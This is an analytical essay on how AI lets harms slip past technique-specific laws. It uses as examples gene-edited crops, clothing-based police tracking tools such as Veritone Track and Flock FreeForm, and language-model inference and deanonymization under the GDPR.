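# How new AI capabilities get around older technology rules

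## Why rules name a technique, and how a new technique escapes them

Most laws about technology exist to prevent some harm or secure some benefit. Legislators may want to stop the police from tracking people across a city without cause, or to keep rival shops from fixing their prices together. But the laws they write often restrict only one way of causing the harm, such as running face recognition on camera footage or making an agreement with a competitor. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now often produce the same result another way, so the harm happens even though everyone obeys the rule.

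The outcome of a rule is what its makers want to prevent or secure, such as the tracking of a person. The mechanism is the means of bringing that outcome about. A mechanism-specific rule applies only to a named technique, input, device or act, while a technology-neutral rule applies to the conduct or result that lawmakers want to prevent, whatever the means. For example, an ordinance that forbids police to use face recognition is mechanism-specific, while one that forbids them to follow a person's movements for weeks without a warrant, by any method, is technology-neutral. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction between "tech-specific" and "tech-neutral" rules in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*.

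### Why lawmakers name the mechanism

Lawmakers have good reasons to name a technique in a rule rather than the harm they want to prevent. A technique is easier to observe than a harm. An inspector can find out whether a laboratory used a certain process, but experts can argue indefinitely about whether the product will damage the countryside in ten years. Naming the technique also gives people fair notice, since they can check in advance whether what they plan to do is forbidden. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models, compares specific rules with broad principles. It says that rules give more legal certainty, make compliance easier for officials to verify, and often cost less to enforce because nobody has to decide each case afresh. It also says that companies may respond to specific rules by ticking boxes or hunting for loopholes.

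A rule on a technique can also take effect before anyone gets hurt, which for some harms is the only useful time to act. Wang and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where regulators control access to materials and prescribe safety protocols for each facility because a court award after a meltdown can't undo the contamination.

Lawmakers also sometimes name a technique because, when they write the rule, it is the only practical way to cause the harm. Banning the technique then has the same effect as banning the harm, and is easier to administer. The problem arises only when another technique becomes a practical way to cause the same harm.

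A rule that names a technique relies on a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for what the rule's makers care about. The American drinking age of 21, for example, uses age as a proxy for maturity because age is easier to check. The rule is under-inclusive because it misses some people who cause the harm, such as reckless forty-year-olds, and over-inclusive because it covers some who don't, such as sensible nineteen-year-olds. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), on the law of online deception, finds that technology-based restrictions tend toward both faults, and connects this to their precise tests for who is covered. It also suggests that these restrictions provide less certainty than they appear to, since a company that obeys one precise rule may still face vague rules that affect the same decision.

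Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that the problem is bright lines, not naming a technology. A speed limit, for example, applies to every kind of car and still catches safe drivers on empty roads. A law could also name a technology but set an open-ended test, such as requiring language models to filter their output for fairness. Wang and colleagues still expect technical triggers to be bright lines, because lawmakers choose such triggers for ease of administration and engineers usually state specifications in numbers.

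### Crop rules and recombinant DNA

Crop law, though it doesn't involve AI, shows how a new technique escapes an old rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Gene-Edited Plants* explains that genetic engineers use recombinant DNA technology to put specific genes into an organism, which can give it traits that conventional breeding cannot. In 1987 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), issued rules for such organisms under its power to control plant pests, which are living things that injure or sicken plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines genetic engineering as "the genetic modification of organisms by recombinant DNA techniques". The rules covered an organism made that way if the gene's donor, the recipient or the organism used to transfer the gene belonged to a listed group of plant pests. APHIS could also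 regulate any other engineered organism that it had reason to believe was a plant pest.

The trigger fitted the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, when, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*, scientists needed plant pests such as viruses or bacteria to modify plants. CRISPR/Cas9, a later gene-editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen spot and can change an organism's own genes without adding foreign ones. In October 2015 a developer wrote to APHIS about a white button mushroom edited with this tool. APHIS replied the following April that the mushroom contained no introduced genetic material, that the agency had no reason to believe it was a plant pest, and that the rules therefore did not apply.

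The developer hid nothing and broke no rule, so this was not evasion. Avoidance means staying within a rule's words while defeating its purpose, and whether the mushroom counts depends on what that purpose was. The rules existed to keep plant pests from spreading, so if an edited mushroom is no more of a pest than an ordinary one, its escape from them did not defeat their purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which sorts the ways companies might escape the European Union's AI Act, uses the blended word "avoision". Its taxonomy separates fitting into an exemption, landing in a category with lighter duties, and staying outside a law's scope altogether, as the mushroom did.

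The American trigger was probably over-inclusive as well. In a Federal Register request for public comment (2026), USDA reports that decades of evaluating engineered plants and microorganisms have not revealed risks materially different from those of conventional ones. USDA was looking for ways to deregulate at the time, so it was not a neutral source, though its own agency did the evaluating. APHIS later addressed over-inclusion by amending the 1987 rules to let a developer petition for release from them by showing that its organism posed no plant-pest risk. The rules had no matching way to bring in a harmful plant made by a method outside the definition, although USDA's general plant-pest rules might still cover it.

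In 2020 APHIS switched to a rule based on an organism's properties instead of the method used to make it. The rule exempted plants that breeders could have developed conventionally and that were unlikely to increase pest risk. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight. So a rule that doesn't name a technique does not automatically cover more organisms. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the 2020 rule for violating administrative procedure law, which brought the older wording back into force. By May 2026 USDA was asking the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones.

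Wang and colleagues write that EU law targeted crops made with recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes, to get commercially desirable traits. They add that these crops may be as risky as the recombinant ones, or riskier. They borrow the legal scholar Dan Burk's phrase "perverse innovations" for products that comply with a regulation's text but evade its purpose.

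The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism broadly, as one with genetic changes that mating or natural recombination would not produce. Recombinant techniques come first in an open-ended list of examples. Mutagenesis also falls within the definition, but an annex exempts it by name. According to the preamble, the directive should not apply to techniques with a record of conventional use and long safety. The legislators therefore exempted mutagenesis deliberately, though one can think they judged badly.

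A French farmers' union argued that newer, more targeted kinds of mutagenesis carried the same dangers as inserting foreign genes. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive covers them (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The judges reasoned that the new methods could achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and could produce modified varieties at a rate "out of all proportion" to older mutagenesis. Exempting them would therefore have compromised the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment. The annex exempts "mutagenesis" without saying which kind, but the directive's broad definition gave the judges room to narrow the word by reading it together with the preamble. The American definition, which refers to recombinant DNA and listed pests, gave APHIS much less room.

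European legislators have since taken the opposite approach, adopting new rules in June 2026 for plants from targeted mutagenesis and from cisgenesis, the transfer of genes between plants that could have crossed anyway. According to the European Commission, the rules apply from 17 July 2028, and until then such plants stay under the 2001 regime. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes a shift toward judging plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them. But the new rules cover only the two named techniques, so whether a plant qualifies still depends on how it was made.

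### Naming what a technology does

Wang and colleagues use the crop example to argue that lawmakers should generally regulate what a technology does and the consequences of its use. A rule tied to one technique, they say, becomes outdated quickly and gives companies a reason to design around it. They accept such rules as a last resort, when a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and when the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They discuss bans on face recognition as one possible case.

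Lawmakers can make a rule more technology-neutral by using a functional definition, which defines a system by what it does rather than how engineers built it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls the EU AI Act's definition of AI technology-neutral because the Act will still cover any system with the abilities it describes, even though the available types of AI may change. But a functional definition is still a proxy for risk. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) compares definitions by technical approach, application and capability, and points out that not every system with a given capability poses a risk that needs regulation. Scholars also dispute how far lawmakers should take neutrality. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that efforts to tailor rules to technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent.

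### The pattern in four steps

With AI as the new technique, the escape runs as follows:

1. A rule blocks route A to a harm, H.
2. Route B to H is impossible or too costly, so the rule seems to block H itself.
3. AI makes route B cheap.
4. H returns, although no one breaks the rule.

Whether the rule deters anyone depends on the cost of route B. Suppose causing H is worth v to some person. Route A takes effort worth a, plus an expected penalty p once the rule exists. Route B costs b and carries no penalty. The person holds back only if a + p > v and b > v. Lawmakers set p, but b came from the state of technology, and they may never have noticed that the rule depended on it. Say v is $1,000 and AI cuts b from $50,000 to $50. Doubling the fine for route A now achieves nothing, because people can use route B instead.

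Wang and colleagues call such barriers structural constraints. Some are physical, some economic, and some "epistemic", meaning that people do not know how to do the thing. They urge regulators to work out which barriers existing law relies on and then ask how AI might weaken them, whether by merging several stages of work into one, finding substitutes for controlled inputs, or cutting time and cost. In their test case, biological weapons, they think the physical barriers probably remain even where AI spreads the knowledge, so making knowledge easier to get does not always make route B easy.

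Analyzing a case requires asking what the rule named, what AI substitutes for it, and whether the gap would exist without AI. The last question is easy to overlook because the new technique is what drew attention to the gap. In crop law, where the new technique was gene editing rather than AI, the gap partly existed already. Breeders could alter plants with chemicals or radiation, which fell outside the American definition and inside the European exemption, and gene editing made this kind of alteration faster and more precise. The answer affects the remedy, because if the gap existed before AI, a new rule aimed only at AI would leave the slower method legal.

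Some gaps are deliberate. A legislature may leave conduct alone because it values the conduct, because proving a violation would take intrusive investigation, or because only a narrower bill could pass. Anyone who calls such a gap a loophole assumes that lawmakers wanted to stop the harm by every route. In the case of European mutagenesis, the annex and the preamble show that they did not. But the reason for a deliberate limit may not hold for newer techniques. The European exemption rested on a long safety record, which methods that emerged after 2001 did not have.

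## Tracking people by clothing and build where face recognition is restricted

Face recognition software measures a face in a photo or video and compares the measurements with stored faces to identify the person. Some American cities and states have restricted police use of it after officers trusted false matches and arrested the wrong people. Many studies have also found the software less accurate on nonwhite faces. But cameras also record people's clothes, hair, accessories and body size. *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reported that police can now buy software called Track, which uses these features to find and follow people.

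The Marshall Project (2025), a news organization that covers criminal justice, concluded that most face-recognition laws don't cover the tool because it doesn't rely on biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behavior). The wording of the laws supports this conclusion in San Francisco, Maine and Montana, but much less clearly in Oakland.

### What the laws cover

The code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019) bans city departments from using face recognition, which it defines as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person "based on an individual's face". Software that looks for a man in a green coat with a large backpack doesn't use his face, so the ban doesn't apply. The Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) also covers processes that capture information about someone without identifying them, but only if they rely on "the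 physical characteristics of an individual's face".

Montana Code Annotated's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025) bars state and local agencies from using continuous facial surveillance. The definition, quoted by Arizmendi in *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*, covers monitoring public places with face recognition "to match faces with a prepopulated list of face images". A search for a green coat falls outside this definition because a coat is not a face and the police need no list of faces to look for it.

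A technique that falls outside a law's definition of face recognition also isn't covered by the law's safeguards. Maine lets police request a face search to identify a suspect only if they have probable cause to believe the person in the image committed a serious crime. State officials must log the requests, courts must exclude results police obtained unlawfully, and people harmed by a violation can sue. A face match alone can't justify an arrest. None of these rules apply to a match on a coat and a backpack, which is usually weaker evidence of who someone is.

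Illinois lawmakers deliberately left descriptions of appearance out of their Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The law firm Sidley (2019) explains that the act governs how "private entities" collect and keep biometric identifiers, so it doesn't limit police departments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Definitions* include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but exclude tattoo descriptions and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". These exclusions suit a data security law, because hair color is visible to everyone and easy to change, while a stolen face scan can't be replaced. Sidley quotes a court on the "substantial and irreversible harm" that can follow if companies fail to protect biometric identifiers. A law meant to prevent tracking would need a different list, because a few ordinary descriptions together can be enough to follow someone.

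In January 2021, Oakland's city council voted unanimously to extend its ban on face recognition to other kinds of biometric surveillance, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) expands the definition of "face recognition" to include logging characteristics of a person's "face, head, or body" to infer, among other things, where the person is. It also bans software that generates information about someone from "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics ascertained from a distance". The preamble mentions an American military laser that identifies people by their heartbeat from up to 200 meters away, and Chinese police tests of software that recognizes people by how they walk.

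Body size is plainly a characteristic of the body, and hair is arguably one of the head. So Oakland police would probably violate the ordinance if they used software to track a heavy man with long hair, even if no camera recorded his face. Clothes and bags are harder to classify. The ordinance doesn't mention them, and few people would call a coat a characteristic of someone's body, so a search for a red coat and a black backpack may well be lawful. The City of Sebastopol, also in California, has the same "face, head, or body" wording.

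San Francisco and Oakland also have a broader rule that requires approval for "surveillance technology". Both cities' definitions cover software meant to process visual information that could be associated with an individual, so they include appearance search. Oakland staff must go through a privacy commission and get the council's approval before they use a new tool. San Francisco police may start using one first if they submit a policy within a year, and may continue after that unless the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, disapproves the policy. They could therefore search by clothing for a year before submitting a policy, although the same code forbids them to use face recognition.

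### How a search by appearance works

Systems of this kind generally work in four steps:

1. A detection model finds each person in a video frame and marks the part of the picture that contains them.
2. Another model describes the person. It may assign labels such as "backpack" or "long dark hair", or produce an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that people who look alike get similar lists.
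3. The software compares these descriptions with the user's request, or with people in other cameras' footage, and ranks the closest matches.
4. It arranges the matches by time and camera into a timeline, and may drop impossible ones, such as a person who would have had to cross the city in a minute.

Developers can also train a model on captioned pictures, so that words and images share one system of embeddings. An officer can then search for "person on skateboard" even if nobody created a skateboard label. The resulting trail doesn't include a name, so police have to get it some other way, for instance by reading the license plate of a car the person gets into.

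A few vague attributes narrow a crowd quickly. Suppose that 10% of people in a city have a heavy build, 20% wear black trousers, 5% wear the local team's shirt and 10% wear a cap. If these attributes are independent, so that having one makes the others no more or less likely, the share of people with all four is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If 200,000 people pass the cameras in a day, about 20 of them fit. But if the police know that their suspect was one of 500 people who passed a certain corner in a certain ten minutes, they should expect only 0.05 accidental matches. Time and place do much of the work, which is why software can follow someone from one camera to the next on a description that would never single them out in the whole city.

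Attributes are rarely independent. If 80% of people in team shirts also wear caps, the share with all four attributes rises to 8 in 10,000. On match days, half the people near the stadium may be wearing the shirt, which raises the share there to 8 in 1,000. School uniforms and cold weather also make people look alike.

The software also mislabels people, because street lighting changes colors and a bag can disappear from view when its owner turns around. If each label is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four labels will be right in only 66% of sightings, so a search that requires all four will miss the suspect about a third of the time. An officer could accept any three of the four instead, but then 42 people in 10,000 would fit the description rather than 1, even on the original assumption that the traits are independent. Errors also accumulate when sightings from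 different cameras are linked into a timeline. If each link is right 95% of the time, a chain of ten links has no errors only 60% of the time, and every sighting after a wrong link may be of a different person.

These percentages are illustrative. MIT Technology Review's article describes a demonstration of Track but gives no measurements of how often the tool follows the wrong person.

### Veritone's Track

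Track, made by the video-analytics company Veritone, follows people across video without using their faces. A user picks attributes such as clothing or build, and Track assembles a timeline of the person across different places and video feeds. Agencies can add footage from body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos and residents' doorbell cameras. Because faces don't have to be visible, police can search video that would be useless for face recognition. A spokesperson said the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart but doesn't let users search by it. Federal prosecutors began using Track for criminal investigations in August 2024. When MIT Technology Review wrote about it in May 2025, it had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. At that time it worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, claimed the company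 was less than a year from running it on live feeds.

Steelberg told the magazine that the vision behind the product started with the question of how the company could help to identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that the product also helps when a face is hidden, which would be a reason to build it even if no city had banned face recognition. But few companies say so openly that they designed a product around a legal limit.

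Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports Veritone's claim that Track uses no biometrics. Nathan Wessler, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that the term "biometric data" is far from clearly defined. He said it generally means lasting characteristics such as faces and fingerprints, but body size is harder to classify. In his view, tracking someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter across many saved videos would be "pretty equivalent to face recognition". The comparison is weaker for someone who changes coats every morning, because a new outfit can interrupt tracking by clothing but doesn't change a face.

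His colleague Jay Stanley called Track "potentially authoritarian" and said it was the first product he had seen that made broad tracking of particular people feasible at scale. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos faster, not a general surveillance tool.

Gacek has a point, because detectives could always watch footage for a man in a red coat. But 200 cameras produce 4,800 hours of video a day. An officer watching at four times normal speed would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, to get through it, and no department would spend that much time on a shoplifter or a protester. Face-recognition laws could leave this method unregulated while it took so much labor, but software removes most of that labor. Wessler says police gain a capability that no officer ever had, and for searches on this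 scale that is true in practice, even if an officer could do each step by hand.

MIT Technology Review could not establish whether agencies had adopted Track in places that forbid face recognition, so it is unclear whether any police force has used it to get around a ban. Veritone had clients in California, but not necessarily in San Francisco or Oakland. Steelberg said that several ongoing cases included video evidence from Track, but would not name them.

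### Flock's searches for people

Flock Safety, which has cameras in more than 6,000 communities, is best known for reading license plates. In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police had used a Flock feature called FreeForm to look for people at least hundreds of times. An officer types a description, such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and AI finds matching footage, sometimes from many hundreds of cameras at once. Some searches mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes a search for a "white woman wearing grey shirt" and reports that Flock denies anyone can search by race.

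Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises searches "without facial recognition". The product also offers real-time alerts for possible matches and searches of footage shared by other agencies, businesses and neighboring properties. The page quotes a police operator who used FreeForm to cut some 6,000 results to three cars. That is a good measure of how far the software narrows a search, but not of how often the right car is among the remaining results.

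Police may still want face recognition as well. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock* (Koebler, 2026) describes another firm that pitched face recognition on Flock's cameras as a way to "close the gap" that Flock leaves. That firm, at least, expects police to pay for something a clothing search doesn't give them.

In August 2026 the magazine WIRED revealed a more ambitious Flock tool, OS Investigate. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, WIRED's reporters reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They found 19 ready-made prompts that search for patterns, 14 of which need no plate, name or physical description. One looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighborhood during the previous 14 days. Another picks out any vehicle that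 went to at least three shops within a three-day period. The tool can then link a plate to names, addresses and relatives. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that it can also find people in an area on a map from a physical description alone.

Chad Marlow of the ACLU told WIRED that officers could use such prompts to go fishing for crimes. Flock didn't dispute the features, but said the tool was in development with a small group of police partners, was separate from the plate-reading product, and might change in its capabilities before any wider release. The files showed the prompts and search forms but not the checks on Flock's servers, so the finished tool may block some of these searches.

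The same month, Flock's chief executive announced new safeguards, described in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Police must enter a case code for each search, and the system will lock out users whose searches look abnormal. Agencies can also choose which types of offense outsiders may search their data for. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, who called the changes "window dressing" because police officers, not judges, still decide whom to search for. Dozens of officers have faced accusations or charges over unauthorized searches, many of them for romantic partners. The codes and lockouts address that abuse, but an officer with a valid case code can still search by clothing.

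Flock also cut its default storage period for plate-reader data from 30 days to seven. ACLU staff pointed out that, by Flock's count, roughly 90% of searches already happen within a week of collection. According to Flock Safety, the default applies to new police customers, and Watford reports for the news service Stateline that existing ones can keep their current periods. A storage limit still constrains every kind of search. In a town that deletes records after seven days, the prompt that covers 14 days of traffic can't search the full period, however capable the software is.

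### Cars without plates

Vehicle tracking has the same problem with definitions. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* discusses a 2024 Flock presentation that promotes a "Vehicle Fingerprint" made up of details such as decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. Police can use it without a full plate number, and can look for vehicles that seem to travel together. Schneier notes that this kind of surveillance is older than AI. ACLU staff object that such searches use the camera network to "generate suspicion" instead of following up suspicions police already have.

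More than a dozen states have laws on plate readers, according to Watford. Whether they cover these searches depends on what each law regulates. A law that covers everything a plate-reading camera records would include bumper stickers, but one that covers only data from reading the characters on a plate would leave out a search for a red pickup with a ladder rack, even though the same camera took the picture. Plate laws are more likely to apply to searches by movement, because the easiest way to know that one car visited three shops is to read its plate at each one. That will change once software can recognize the car by its dents and stickers.

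Rankin and Lauer report that Republicans in Congress filed at least two bills in July 2026 to restrict plate-reader technology. If those bills define the technology by its ability to read license plates, they will leave the same loophole.

### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act defines remote biometric identification systems by what they do, an approach that ought to cope better with new techniques. Article 3's definition covers AI systems for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with data in a reference database. Under Recital 17, in the Act's preamble, the definition applies regardless of the technology or the type of biometric data. The Act forbids police to use such systems in real time in public places, apart from listed exceptions, and puts conditions on other uses.

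A search by clothing still seems to fall outside the Act's definition of biometric identification. Biometric data under the Act comes from a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Build and gait can qualify, and the preamble mentions body shape and posture, but clothing such as a cowboy hat does not. The search also lacks a reference database in the ordinary sense, because the officer compares footage with a typed description, not with stored data about known people. A trail with no name attached may also not identify anyone until somebody links it to another record.

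It is harder to say whether the restrictions cover matching a person's build across cameras. If police take one image of a suspect and search other footage for the same body shape, a court could treat that image as a very small reference database, or could decide that following an unnamed person isn't identification. European data protection law may apply to the footage either way, though it doesn't ban the search outright.

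The European definition is neutral about the technology, but it specifies the input and the method of comparison. Oakland's ordinance can apply even when no reference database is used, and it mentions a person's location as well as their identity. It therefore probably covers more tracking by build than the European definition does, but neither text clearly covers a search for clothes alone.

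## Sensitive facts that are inferred instead of collected

Face-recognition laws don't cover a search for someone in a green coat because they apply only to faces. Many privacy laws are also tied to specific kinds of information. They restrict how companies use a list of sensitive facts, such as a person's religion, health or sexual orientation. These laws are simplest to apply when a company asks people for these facts or buys them from someone who did. But companies can now often deduce a listed fact from records that aren't on the list, such as purchases, locations and forum posts. Facts deduced this way are called inferred data.

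The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, shows how these laws work. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground to use such data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't override. It must also tell people what it is doing with their data and why. Article 9 bans the use of certain categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions but legitimate interest isn't, so a business that wants to use data in these categories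 usually has to ask the person for consent.

When a company asks people for information, they can refuse to give it. A customer who doesn't want a shop to know she is pregnant can leave the question blank, but this protects her only if the shop has no other way to find out.

### How ordinary records add up

Suppose that 500 of a shop's 10,000 customers, or 5%, have a certain illness. The shop sells three products that these customers buy more often than others do:

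| Product | Buyers among customers with the illness | Buyers among other customers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a signal is among people with a trait than among people without it. If the purchases are independent within each group, the number of customers with the illness who buy all three products is

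500 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60,

and the number of other customers who do so is

9,500 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 19.

So 60 of the 79 people who buy all three, or about 76%, have the illness. Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio does the same calculation for any trait. Here the odds begin at 5 to 95 and end at 60 to 19.

Each purchase is weak evidence on its own. Product A alone raises the chance of illness only from 5% to 17%. But weak signals are plentiful, and three more with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the chance to 96%.

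Real signals often overlap. If people buy B mainly because they have already bought A, B adds nothing, and the chance after all three purchases is 51% instead of 76%. The shop would also be wrong about 19 healthy customers. These mistakes hardly matter if the shop only sends coupons, but they matter a lot if an insurer or employer buys the list.

The shop does need to know the health of some customers to estimate the ratios, but a few hundred who filled in a survey may be enough. The other customers can refuse the survey and still end up on the list, because the shop applies what it learned from the volunteers to everyone's purchases. Individual consent therefore can't fully control this kind of knowledge.

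### What language models can infer

Companies could infer sensitive facts before chatbots existed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their statistical model distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, and few of the likes it relied on were obviously connected with sexuality. But building the model required volunteers whose traits the researchers already knew, and the same kind of record for every person.

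Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text, remove much of this work because they can guess at a trait from whatever someone has written, without a special data set for it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Staab and colleagues, who found that LLMs infer location, occupation and income from online text with high accuracy. It also describes AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating LLM agents whose developers report 85–92% accuracy in extracting sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts.

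These results don't show that models are equally good at inferring every trait on the European list. Location, occupation and income are not on it, and people hint at their city more often than at their health. Accuracy can also mislead for rare traits. If 5% of people have an illness, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but identifies none of the people who are ill. A better test is what share of the people a model labels as ill are actually ill, and what share of ill people it misses.

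### Putting a name to a pseudonym

Inferred details can also reveal who someone is. Lermen and colleagues tested this in several settings, using accounts whose owners they already knew so they could check the answers.

The most realistic test involved 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an LLM agent a description of each person and access to the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to answer in the rest of the cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25–52% of them, and 72–90% of the names it gave were right.

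The researchers also used interviews with 125 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and released. The agent tried to identify the scientists in the 33 transcripts in which they discussed their past research. It appears to have identified nine, and two other identifications were probably wrong. There was no answer key, so the researchers judged the matches by hand.

The larger tests matched accounts against a fixed pool of candidates. They measured recall (the share of people the system correctly identified) at a set precision (the share of its answers that were right). The table gives recall at 99% precision, except for the last figure, which is at 90%.

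| Task | People to identify | Candidates | Recall with LLMs | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums, from film opinions alone | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

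The film result is low because most users revealed little. Nearly half had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts. People who post more details are easier to identify. At 90% precision, the researchers identified 3.1% of users with one film in common but 48.1% of those with ten or more. A larger pool of accounts makes identification only somewhat harder. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%.

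These figures may overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page probably doesn't mind being found and may write more freely than a whistleblower would. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the share of wrong answers should carry over to real cases.

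Every person in the tests described in the table had a match among the candidates, which would rarely be true in practice. If only a share π of people have a match, then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N),

where T is the share of people with a match whom the system identifies correctly, F is the share it matches to the wrong account, and N is the share of people without a match whom it matches to somebody anyway. When π is small, N matters most. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if one person in 10,000 has a match, recall stays at 9% or higher with 90% precision. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system had made no mistakes on any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its answers would be right. The claim about very rare matches is therefore much weaker than the result for LinkedIn.

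A skilled investigator could already identify many of the people behind forum accounts from the same clues AI uses, but it might take hours for each one. With AI, someone can now try this on every account in a forum for a few dollars each.

### When anonymous data becomes personal

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26 in its preamble, data is not anonymous if someone could identify the person it describes by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time required and the available technology.

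This test responds to new techniques in the opposite way from a ban on face recognition. Cheaper identification makes more data personal and so brings more of it under the law. A redacted interview might have counted as anonymous when identifying the speaker took a day of detective work, and might not once software can do it for $4. (For the forum that hosts an account, posts under a pseudonym were often personal data anyway, since the forum usually has an email address or network address for the user.)

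A university that publishes redacted interviews can't know what models will be able to do with them in three years, and it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that text can still reveal sensitive attributes after commercial software has removed the explicit identifiers. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to user data, but that wouldn't protect text already in circulation.

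### How the European list came to cover deductions

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, opinions and beliefs, and data "concerning" health and sexuality. The text doesn't specify whether a record can reveal a fact that must be inferred from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held in three judgments that it can.

Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. An ethics commission would then publish parts of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. Names aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but a reader could deduce the man's sexual orientation from his partner's name. The EU's Court of Justice held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data, because a narrower reading would weaken the protection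 the GDPR is meant to give.

Meta collected records of its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their Facebook accounts. In Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, the Court held that these records are sensitive if they can reveal a listed fact, as a visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page might. It doesn't matter whether the fact is true or whether Meta was trying to learn it. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

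In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon (case C-21/23). The medicines were available only from pharmacies, but some didn't need a prescription. The Court held that the order details were health data even though a customer might have been buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer was enough. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite because he thought conclusions about a buyer's health were too speculative.

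Together these judgments close much of the gap for inferred data in Europe, but they don't settle how probable an inference must be to count as revealing a sensitive fact. In the shop example, a purchase of product A raises the estimated chance of illness from 5% to 17%. If that is enough to reveal the illness, many receipts are health data. Surnames can also be evidence of ethnic origin, and grocery orders can be evidence of religion. Nearly any record is evidence about some listed trait, and a more capable model can infer more from it.

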